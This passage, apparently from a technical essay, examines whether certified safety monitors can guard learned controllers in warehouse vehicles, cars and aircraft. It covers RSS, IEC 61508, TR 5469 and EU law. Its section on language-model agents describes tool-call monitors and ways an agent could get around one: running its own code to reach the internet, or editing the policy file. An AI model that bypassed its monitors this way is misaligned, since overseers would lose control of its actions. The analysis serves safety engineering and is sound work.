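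It is less clear why Uber switched off Volvo's system. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), Uber's explanation in the NTSB's preliminary report was that this would "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Either conflict could have caused erratic braking, so the explanations are compatible. But the direct evidence that false alarms led to weaker protection is the one-second delay in Uber's own software.

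Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph, and the NTSB says the system could avoid or reduce collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. Even if the system had braked late and imperfectly, that would have been better than leaving it off. The NTSB told the US Senate that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by deactivating Volvo's system without fully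 replacing what it did.

A supplier of reusable monitors could prevent one of the two technical conflicts. If the monitor stops the vehicle by removing an enabling signal, the brakes never receive two conflicting commands. The radar conflict is harder to prevent, because the supplier does not know which sensors each integrator will fit beside the monitor's own.

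## Hazards that a fixed rule cannot detect

The fifth premise of the argument for transfer is that a fixed rule on quantities the monitor can measure is enough to detect the hazards. Where this premise is false, the rule does not cover some dangerous commands, and making the monitor more reliable does not help. Some hazards arise because the machine fails to do something, and a monitor is much better at preventing actions than at causing them. Other hazards depend on facts that no simple sensor can detect, such as whether an object is a person.

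### Preventing actions and requiring them

A safety kernel works by blocking commands. If every motor command has to pass through the kernel, and the kernel blocks any above 1.5 m/s, no application program can make the vehicle go faster. But the kernel cannot make a program choose a sensible route or lower a pallet when required. Rushby therefore claimed a guarantee only against certain faults of commission, not against faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should.

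Rushby's argument was informal and applied only to kernels. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave a proof for any monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the program's past steps, but no information about its future steps or about what the program might have done instead. It can therefore enforce only rules that are broken at an identifiable moment and whose violation cannot be undone by anything the program does later. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, even when they have nothing to do with injury. For example, "The vehicle never exceeds 1.5 m/s" is a safety property, but "The vehicle eventually delivers every pallet" is not, because however late the vehicle is, it could still deliver them.

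A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A program breaks this rule at an identifiable moment, but the monitor can't prevent the breach by stopping the program, because time continues to pass. The same applies to the requirement that the warehouse vehicle's brakes act within 0.2 seconds. No monitor can enforce its own deadline, so the integrator needs separate evidence about timing.

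A monitor with a fallback can insert actions as well as block them, so it can enforce some rules that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot. The integrator then has to show that the inserted action will work.

### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

The warehouse vehicle suits a monitor very well because doing nothing is usually safe and, with a spring-applied brake, even braking only requires withholding current. However, a vehicle that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it, so the rule "stop when someone is close" then conflicts with the rule "keep the exit clear". The integrator could forbid the vehicle to enter that area unless the way through is free, but a person might still step in front of it halfway across.

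An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping. Even a prohibition such as "never fly into the ground" requires it to act, for example by pulling up, which takes enough speed, working controls and room to climb. Many of Hook and colleagues' simulated recoveries failed near the aeroplane's minimum flying speed, where it has little speed to exchange for height. A monitor also cannot land an aircraft by blocking commands. A supplier of aircraft monitors would therefore have to include much more of the fallback in the safety argument than a supplier of vehicle monitors.

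### An attempt at a general safety kernel

In the 1990s, John Knight and Kevin Wika of the University of Virginia investigated how many of a real machine's hazards fit fixed rules. Their paper, *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, examined two systems. One was an experimental surgical device that used magnetic coils to pull a small magnet, called a seed, through a patient's brain. The other was the university's research reactor.

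Knight and Wika found 42 safety policies for the surgical device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor. Most of their examples are limits on measurable quantities. For example, if the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second, the coil currents must go to zero. If the water in the reactor pool falls below a set level, the control rods must shut the reactor down. The policies for both systems fitted the same 12 categories and differed mainly in details such as numerical limits, so they proposed a reusable kernel that would take these details as parameters.

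One reactor policy required the control program to adjust the regulating rod at least once per second. A kernel cannot compel the program to do this correctly, but it could shut the reactor down when a second passes without an adjustment. An integrator can often replace a required action with a prohibition in this way, provided the machine has a safe state it can enter.

The prototype kernel was meant to enforce policies from only the six of the 12 categories closest to device operation. Including the other six would have brought smaller benefits and made the kernel more expensive and harder to verify. Knight's *Safety Analysis* reports that the team built such a kernel for the surgical device and that it performed very well in tests, but gives no figures. Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* also concluded that a kernel could enforce a significant set of policies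 directly related to device operation. This is encouraging evidence for premise 5, but it comes from two systems that already had precise physical limits.

Engineers also could not have reused the kernel in the same way as SAFERTOS. A tool generated the kernel's source code from a formal specification of the policies, so each application would have had different code. A supplier could have reused the tool and its general design, but not test results for one fixed piece of machine code. An engine that reads its limits from configuration data avoids this problem, but it can apply only the types of rule that its supplier built in.

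The surgical device found the seed by analysing images from X-ray cameras, so even its simple speed limit depended on that analysis. Another policy cut the currents if the vision system could not locate the seed during a movement, but it did not deal with cases where the system located the seed in the wrong place.

### Rules that need a classifier

A laser scanner measures distance directly and does not need to identify the object. If the warehouse wants its vehicle to pass within 0.3 m of a pallet but stay 2 m away from a person, the monitor needs a classifier, which is software that assigns each object to a category. For camera images, a classifier is usually a neural network. A right-of-way rule needs still more information, such as which route has priority and the colour of a signal.

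The best-known attempt to turn such rules into mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

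For the first rule, they consider a car following another in the same lane. The front car may brake suddenly. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car at no more than b_f. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

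If the front object is stationary, the last term is zero. With the warehouse vehicle's figures, the formula gives 1.28 m, the same distance as in the earlier calculation for a vehicle that accelerates before it brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car will never hit the car in front if it responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe. The proof holds whatever software chooses the car's other actions, which makes the rule attractive for a fixed monitor. But it holds only if the positions, speeds and braking rates used in the rule are correct.

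Suppose both cars appear to be travelling at 20 m/s. The monitor uses a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. It calculates a safe distance of 40.4 m. An error in just one of these values can make that distance too short.

| True situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| All values correct | 40.4 m |
| Front car is travelling at 18 m/s | 45.1 m |
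| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |

The second row is an error of perception, and the last two are wrong assumptions about behaviour and brakes. The rear car cannot determine exactly how hard the front car can brake. If the monitor assumed the front car could stop instantly, it would require a gap of 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it, and argue that regulators should set reasonable values instead.

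The formula also misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car waits one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels less distance before stopping, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 4 m before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, so a car following 3 m behind would hit the front car. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. If a supplier had fixed the formula in ROM without stating that assumption in the safety manual, the monitor would have repeated the error in every vehicle with good brakes.

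### Responsibility and harm

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident. Collisions can still happen, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. In one of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive on as if she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, it may hit her, but under RSS it is not responsible.

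The risk target for a safety function includes injuries regardless of who is to blame. If warehouse workers step out of a marked walkway once a week, the integrator has to account for this even if the vehicle had right of way. A vehicle whose monitor complies perfectly with RSS could therefore still exceed its SIL 3 limit.

All such models exclude something. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes a "no comet" assumption, under which the car is not responsible for a collision that a comet causes. That exclusion is harmless because comets hardly ever land on roads. The integrator needs similar evidence for every exclusion that matters. It is harder to justify excluding people who leave marked walkways, because that happens much more often.

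### When the monitor shares the controller's perception

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that only a sensing failure can lead to an accident if other road users behave within the RSS assumptions and nothing else in the car fails. This is meant to show engineers which sensing errors matter, but it also makes the guarantee depend heavily on perception.

An integrator might reuse the learned controller's perception software for the monitor, because it already produces a list of people, vehicles and pallets with their positions. A single perception error could then make both the controller and the monitor fail. Suppose the software mistakes a person kneeling in grey overalls for a pallet. The controller steers within 0.3 m of the person. The monitor receives the same list, applies its rule for pallets and allows the command, even though the rule and the monitor's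 code are both correct.

Such errors belong to M₁, the shared-failure term in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, and a perfect monitor would not reduce M₁. If the shared perception misses a person in the vehicle's path once in 10,000 hours, M₁ is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 1,000 times the SIL 3 limit.

The perception network has also become part of the safety function, because the vehicle stops for a person only if the network recognises one. The integrator would need SIL 3 evidence for the network, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Each time developers retrained the network, the monitor's input would change, even though the monitor's code stayed the same.

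A safety function can also depend on learned estimates in less obvious ways. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a function that measures the current distance directly but calculates the safe distance from estimates such as road friction. If a network estimated friction from camera images, a wet road that looked dry would make the calculated safe distance too short, even if the distance sensor were accurate.

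An integrator can still use a learned perception network to enlarge the stopping zone when it recognises a person, provided the network can never shrink the zone below the fixed minimum. If the network misses someone, the vehicle still has the scanner and the fixed zone. The integrator can then leave the network out of the safety function, as long as the safety argument does not rely on the larger zone.

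### Simple sensors, margins and smaller areas

The most direct way to address the problem of shared perception is to give the monitor its own simple sensors. A scanner that stops the vehicle for any object does not need to distinguish people from pallets. However, the vehicle will also stop for empty boxes and hanging plastic, which causes delays, and the scanner still can't detect anything outside its plane or behind a rack.

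Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing subsystems, each able to detect any given object. They argue that this would reduce the recorded driving data needed to support a target of one fatality in 10⁹ hours from 10⁹ hours to about 10⁵. If two subsystems failed independently, each could fail in one hour out of about 32,000, and both would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But complex subsystems tend to fail together on difficult cases. For example, two camera-based neural networks may both miss a person in fog. A camera and a laser scanner probably share fewer weaknesses, but an integrator would have to demonstrate this for the hazards in question.

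Another reply is to add a margin for error. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests deriving the margin from an assumed limit on how far an object's perceived position can be from its true one. If the warehouse scanner can be wrong by 5 cm, the integrator lengthens the stopping zone by 5 cm. This works well for a sensor with a known error, but it doesn't help when the system mistakes a person for a pallet, because that error can't be measured as a distance.

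Salay and colleagues extended the idea to categories, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes. Their version of RSS takes a set of possible worlds from the perception system and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If an object may be a pallet or a person, the vehicle must keep the distance required for a person. The perception system's confidence that the set includes the true world gives a lower bound on the probability that the action is safe. This bound is only as good as the evidence for that confidence. If the network is almost certain that a kneeling person is a pallet, the set may leave out the true world.

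Koopman and colleagues argue that treating a limit that usually holds as if it always did "simply buries the problem". A series of wildly wrong readings is always possible, and a fast-moving vehicle has little time to take more. Setting every value to its true worst case is hardly better, because the safe following distance on an icy hill is so much longer than on a dry, flat road that few people would want a car that always kept it.

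They solve this by dividing the operating area into small, strictly defined sets of conditions and proving the rule separately for each. For the warehouse, these might be a flat aisle, a 3% ramp and an area for heavy pallets, with stopping zones of 1.05, 1.23 and 1.43 m respectively. The remaining uncertainty is whether the monitor has selected the right set. If it uses the flat-aisle zone on the ramp, the vehicle may stop too late, so the sensor that identifies the area becomes part of the safety function. A simple marker in the floor could identify the area without machine learning.

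The integrator can also remove hazards from the area, for example by using fences and interlocked gates to keep people out of the aisles. The monitor then no longer has to recognise people there. Where a rack hides a walkway, RSS would require the vehicle to allow for someone stepping out at a limited speed. If a person could appear 0.6 m ahead, the vehicle would have to slow to about 1.07 m/s there to stop in time, even before allowing for the person's own movement. The monitor could enforce this lower speed with a map of the blind corners. Premise 5 can be true of such a warehouse, but someone has to redraw the map whenever the racks move.

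### Agents that act through software tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and acts by calling tools, which are software functions for tasks such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. Its hazards can rarely be measured as a speed or distance, but a monitor can check each tool call before the tool runs. CaMeL and AgentSpec, two systems from 2025, check tool calls against fixed policies.

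One of Schneider's examples, a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file, would suit such an agent. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it blocks every attempt to send. The check is the same whichever model chose the call, so a developer can replace the model without changing the monitor.

A policy can also limit a running total. Knight and Wika's surgical device had a limit of 100 millirem on the total X-ray dose in one operation. A shop could similarly limit its customer-service agent to £500 of refunds a day. Without that limit, the agent could give away thousands of pounds in refunds that were each small enough to pass.

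The supplier could freeze the enforcement engine, the code that receives each call, updates the state and permits or blocks the action. Its specification would be short, and the supplier could test or even prove that it always blocks a call the policy forbids. The engine resembles SAFERTOS, and the same one could serve a hospital, a bank and a shop.

The policies would differ for each customer and change with the tools. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, and some may be hard to find. An agent might put a customer's address into a calendar invitation or a request to a website. If the policy covers only the email tool, the engine will allow both. Like the machine model in a vehicle's monitor, the definition of each tool's effects can be wrong even when the engine is correct. Whenever the customer adds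 a tool, someone has to check its effects against all the policies.

As in premise 3, the monitor also has to be complete and isolated. An agent that can run its own program to contact the internet directly can bypass the engine, and one that can edit the policy file can remove a restriction.

Fixed policies block legitimate tasks because they are often stricter than their purpose requires. The rule against sending a message after reading a file is meant to prevent leaks, but Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind cannot enforce a policy that forbids only leaks. Whether a message leaks information depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule. Suppose an office agent receives 100 tasks, 30 of which involve reading a file and then sending a message, and one of those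 30 would leak a secret. The rule prevents the leak but also blocks the 29 legitimate tasks.

A more precise policy could record which data came from the file and block only messages that contain that data. The agent would complete more tasks, but the monitor would have to track the data through every step, including any summary the language model writes. If the monitor treats the whole summary as secret, it will again block some harmless messages.

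Blocking a call is not always safe either. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, a policy stops the seller from doing anything except providing the service. The policy cannot make the seller provide it, so the seller may stop there. An agent that loses access to its tools halfway through a sale could leave the customer with neither the goods nor the money. As with an aircraft, the designer needs a fallback that can finish or reverse the job, but some actions, such as emailing a stranger, cannot be reversed.

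Many hazards depend on what a message means. A fixed list of tools and amounts cannot determine whether a letter is defamatory or medical advice is dangerous. For these hazards, developers can use a guard model, a second learned model that reads the agent's proposed action and judges whether to allow it. A guard model may catch dangerous actions that no fixed policy describes, but it does not fit the SAFERTOS pattern. Like a learned controller, it has no explicit specification for reviewers to check it against. Freezing its weights would prevent retraining from changing its behaviour but would not provide a specification. If the guard model and the agent learned from similar data, they may also misjudge the same message, just as a vehicle's monitor and controller can make the same perception error.

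A developer can still place a guard model behind the fixed engine and let it block calls that the policies allow. The guard model should not be able to approve a call that the policies forbid, just as the network in the vehicle example may only enlarge the stopping zone.

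## What must be assessed again when the learned controller changes

According to the argument for transfer, an integrator can change the learned controller without recertifying the monitor. In the warehouse vehicle, the usual change is new weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the controller does. New weights do not affect the monitor's certificate as long as the monitor's code, hardware and conditions of use stay the same. But they can affect the integrator's assessment of the whole vehicle, which relies on the rate of dangerous commands, λ, and the monitor's coverage of them.

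The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already has rules for such changes. It requires an impact analysis before a modification, and it lists a change to the protected machine or its use as one reason for a modification. The analysis must include enough hazard and risk assessment to decide which earlier steps to repeat. IEC kept a clause on modification in its 2025 draft of the third edition.

The 2010 edition also limits how reliable an integrator can claim an uncertified control system to be when its failures create demands on a safety function. The integrator must support the claimed rate of dangerous failures with evidence, such as operating experience, and cannot claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The control system must be separate from and independent of the safety function.

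This limit sets a minimum for the monitor's coverage. With 99.9% coverage, the warehouse vehicle needed λ below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which the integrator may claim if the evidence supports it. With 99% coverage, λ would have to be below 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is slightly lower than the integrator may claim. A rule that covers less than 99% of dangerous commands therefore cannot support a SIL 3 claim with an uncertified controller, however well the controller drives.

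### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, gives international guidance on AI in safety systems. India adopted an identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report sets no binding requirements. It includes a classification, offered only as an example, with one scale for how a system uses AI and another for how well existing standards can deal with the technology.

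| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network recognises people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs that the scanner is failing |
| B1 | Used only during development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool derives the monitor's braking rule from data |
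| B2 | Used only during development, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller's driving determines how often the monitor must brake |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer counts pallets from photographs |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain components from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

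At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs appropriate additional requirements, and ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set for class III when the report came out. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for all three classes, so the integrator does not have to decide which class a neural network belongs to. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

### Why segregation alone is not enough for level D

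A supplier of reusable monitors would like every learned controller to count as level D, because integrators could then retrain the controller, or let it keep learning in use, without meeting additional requirements for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a sandbox or hypervisor as an example of the separation that level D needs. Premise 3 requires this kind of protection, which a separate chip for the monitor would also provide.

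But the text's example for level C is AI that makes a safety system act more or less often. A learned controller that drives among people has this effect even if it can't reach the monitor's memory or delay its code. The warehouse controller therefore appears to belong at level C. If an assessor also puts the controller's neural network in class III, the integrator has no recognised set of requirements to follow.

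An integrator would have a weak case for claiming that the monitor provides the "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" that level D requires. The monitor controls the vehicle's behaviour, but it is also the safety function that the controller affects. The claim would hold only if the risk stayed within its target at every demand rate, and the earlier calculations showed that it doesn't.

Even level C fits the controller poorly. According to a note in TR 5469, this level includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The warehouse vehicle meets its target only if λ stays low, so a bad set of weights would be critical.

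Engineers do not always apply the distinction strictly. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen will spread. The paper places the AI at level D because a separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. But an operator who trusted a wrong prediction might let a leak grow until the shutdown system had to act. The AI would then have changed the demand rate, which suggests level C.

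The right level can also depend on the site. Suppose the warehouse vehicle works behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts power to its motor. People determine how often the gate opens, so the learned controller doesn't affect the demand rate. If the fence can withstand a collision at top speed, and the vehicle always stops before anyone can reach it, level D is reasonable. In an open aisle, the same vehicle with the same weights would be at level C.

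### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes. Under the 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I, and it applies to class II when combined with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft has no such provision for class III, although a note allows the concept of a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs it. The scope of the draft of part 3, on software, mentions classes II and III in an incomplete phrase, so it is unclear whether the standard applies to them.

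IEC's summary of the changes in the final text of part 1 still includes a clarification about AI and its technology classes, but IEC has not yet published the final scope, so the exact conditions for each class are known only from the draft. According to the summary, the requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis, and the text refers to outside guidance for the rest. Most of the detail about AI will therefore have to come from TS 22440.

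TS 22440 has three parts, and none appears to be final:

| Part | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | In development; German adoption project began in February 2025 |
| 2 | Guidance | In development; German adoption project began in February 2025 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

The dates for the German projects come from listings by DIN, the national standards body, including its *Artificial intelligence* entries for parts 1 and 2. The date for part 3 comes from the ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence*. In October 2026, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, integrators who want to use class II technology in a safety function will have to wait for the requirements that edition refers to.

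All three parts cover using a safety function without AI to protect a system that contains AI, as in the warehouse vehicle. Experts from the international committees on AI and functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. They could settle whether a controller that changes only the demand rate needs additional requirements, and what evidence an integrator should collect after retraining it.

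The monitor contains no AI, so it has no technology class, and its supplier can follow IEC 61508 as for any other software. The new edition of the standard should make the monitor's settings easier to deal with. IEC has separated guidance on data-driven systems from guidance on software that people configure with data. The draft configuration guidance distinguishes between fixed, limited and open functionality, and recommends how to adapt the development process to each. A monitor with a fixed braking rule and a few numerical settings would need much less work than one that let the integrator write new rules.

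### European law on machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the whole vehicle, but its definition of machinery also includes software that acts as a safety component (IoT M2M Council, *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*). A company that sold a monitor separately in the EU would therefore have its own legal duties.

The regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and to assess such systems when they are built into a machine. This rule doesn't cover a fixed monitor, because its behaviour doesn't evolve. The monitor may still fall into another category, such as logic units for safety functions. The supplier can assess these products itself only if it follows harmonised European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

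The learned controller also does not need third-party assessment under this rule if it has no part in the safety function. It does have a part if the vehicle brakes for a person only when the controller's perception network recognises one. The integrator might then argue that a network with frozen weights is not "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a system that learns during operation but is harder to apply to one that engineers retrain and release every month.

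Self-evolving control systems must meet other requirements even when they perform no safety function. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The monitor could help with the first requirement by stopping the vehicle at the edge of a permitted zone.

The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" is especially important for retraining. A physical or digital change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protective measures necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

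A manufacturer that plans for monthly retraining in its original risk assessment can therefore release new weights without making a substantial modification, as long as the weights stay within the plan. The plan would have to state the limits, such as the top speed, the loads and the highest acceptable λ. A warehouse that installed its own weights to make the vehicle drive faster, and then needed a new scanner to keep it safe, could become the vehicle's manufacturer under the law.

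The EU's AI Act would have added further duties for AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from section A to section B of the Act's annex of product laws. Products covered by section A laws are directly subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, while section B laws deal with AI through their own rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

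Machine manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The EU will instead write the main technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. Shortly before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that manufacturers could rely on suitable standards developed under the AI Act until machinery-specific standards exist.

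The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by section A. The second date would still matter to a company that used a learned safety component in a lift, but neither date now sets the deadline for the maker of the warehouse vehicle. A monitor that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act, so these duties would not apply to it in any product.

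### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has a standard for the same arrangement, F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It deals with a "complex function", such as a learned controller, that developers cannot assure by the usual methods. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. An input manager checks the data that these parts use.

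Under F3269, developers must assure the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function to the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but they don't have to assure the complex function, here the learned controller, to that level. F3269 therefore supports the idea of changing the controller while keeping the same monitor, but the monitor still depends on the aircraft. The developer has to justify the monitor's limits and show that the recovery function works from every state in which it may have to take over. Following F3269 also doesn't guarantee approval, because the aviation authority decides whether to accept the standard for a particular aircraft.

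The best-known example of a learned controller that changed often comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began flying learned controllers on it in December 2022 as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023, a learned controller flew the X-62A in a simulated dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

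DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. So engineers could make large changes between flights without spending years on conventional certification each time. The line count is not a measure of how many different controllers flew, because retraining can change a network's behaviour without changing any lines of code.

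The aircraft's safety system could disengage the experimental software when the aircraft exceeded set limits. Human safety pilots on board could also switch the software off and take over. DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

The warehouse vehicle has no equivalent of the X-62A's safety pilots. A pilot can notice a danger that no one has written a rule for, such as another aircraft behaving strangely, and can choose among many ways of escaping it. The pilots therefore protected against some dangers that a monitor alone would not. The flights are also weaker evidence for the fixed limits, because those limits never had to protect the aircraft on their own.

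The sample is also small, at 21 flights. Even if nobody had needed to intervene on any of them, that would show with 95% confidence only that intervention is necessary on fewer than about 13% of flights. This calculation assumes that every flight tested the same controller, but the purpose of the programme was to change it.

### Seven changes to the warehouse vehicle

The table below assumes that the warehouse vehicle's monitor runs on its own chip with its own scanner, and that only one thing changes at a time.

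| Change | Evidence that stands | Assumptions to check again | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same limits | The monitor's certificate, its settings and the braking measurements | The rate of dangerous commands, the monitor's coverage, and the load on any shared network | Driving tests with the new weights, including difficult situations from earlier versions |
| Higher speed | Tests of the monitor's code, if the new speed is within its permitted range | Stopping zone, scanner range and the controller's behaviour at the new speed | Braking from the new top speed, zone selection and driving tests |
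| Heavier load | Tests of the monitor's code, timing and scanner | Braking rate, stability and any load that extends beyond the vehicle | Braking with the heaviest load on the worst permitted floor, and driving tests |
| New site | Tests of the monitor's code and hardware | Slopes, floor surfaces, blind corners, people's behaviour, and coverage | Braking and detection at the worst places on the site, and driving tests there |
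| New sensor for the monitor | The braking measurements, and tests of code that the sensor does not affect | Smallest detectable object, field of view, error, delay and message format | Detection, lost and corrupted messages, total response time and stopping |
| New compiler for the monitor | Requirements, design, hazard analysis and braking measurements | Compiler version and settings in the safety manual | All tests of the new machine code, including timing, and a stopping test |
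| New chip for the monitor | Requirements, design, test procedures and measurements of the brakes alone | Processor, kernel version, clock, power supply and behaviour during a reset | All tests of the monitor and kernel on the new chip, including hardware faults, and stopping tests |

New weights invalidate less evidence than any other change to the controller, but the evidence they invalidate is among the hardest to replace. If the monitor and the controller share a chip, the integrator might also have to repeat the timing tests.

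A higher speed, a heavier load or a new site can make the vehicle unsafe without any change to its software. At 2 m/s, for example, the stopping distance would rise from 1.05 m to about 1.73 m. The integrator would enter the new value, and the monitor's supplier would have to act only if the value was outside the certified range. The controller also needs new driving tests. It may have learned to pass close to racks at 1.5 m/s, and with a heavier pallet the same manoeuvre could swing the load into an aisle.

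A new sensor is harder to classify. If it sends the same kind of distance reading as the old one, the monitor's code can stay the same, but the integrator needs evidence for every step from detecting the obstacle to producing that reading. If the new sensor responds more slowly, the integrator must also lengthen the stopping zone. A sensor with a different message format may require new monitor code, which the supplier would have to assess.

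A new compiler invalidates the monitor's old test results, but not those for a kernel in ROM. The third edition of the IEC standard adds a binding annex on confidence in software tools, and the draft bases that confidence partly on how the developer uses each tool. The integrator will need to repeat the tests and check that the new compiler meets the annex's requirements.

A new chip affects the most evidence. The integrator needs a version of the kernel for the new processor and must recheck for failures that the monitor and the rest of the vehicle could share. IEC has added requirements on such common-cause failures to part 2 of the third edition and moved its material on semiconductors to a new document, IEC 61508-2-1.

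Several of these changes often happen together. An integrator may retrain the controller because the warehouse has bought heavier pallets, then raise the speed to make up for longer loading times. The new driving tests have to cover the heavier pallets at the higher speed, because a controller that passed with them at the old speed might fail at the new one.

### Releasing new weights

Frequent retraining makes it hard to collect enough evidence about each version. The 33,000 hours needed to show that λ is low enough would take the fleet of 40 vehicles about five weeks. If the integrator releases new weights every month, each version will be replaced before the evidence for it is complete. An operator with 400 vehicles would need three and a half days, but neither fleet could measure coverage that quickly.

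The integrator also needs some evidence before the new version drives near people. The integrator could run it alongside the old version, without letting it control the vehicle, and compare their commands. This can reveal obvious errors, such as a command to accelerate towards a person. But the old version controls where the vehicle goes, so the comparison doesn't test the new version in the situations that its own driving would create. The integrator could next let the new version drive in a fenced area with dummies in place of people, and then on a few vehicles in the open aisles at a lower speed.

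After the release, the monitor's log can provide an early warning. At the highest acceptable λ, the fleet of 40 would produce about 2.6 dangerous commands a month, and seven or more would occur by chance in about one month in 60. The integrator could decide in advance to restore the previous weights as soon as the log shows seven justified interventions within a month. The log would not include dangerous commands that the monitor's rule does not cover, so the integrator would also need reports of collisions and near misses.

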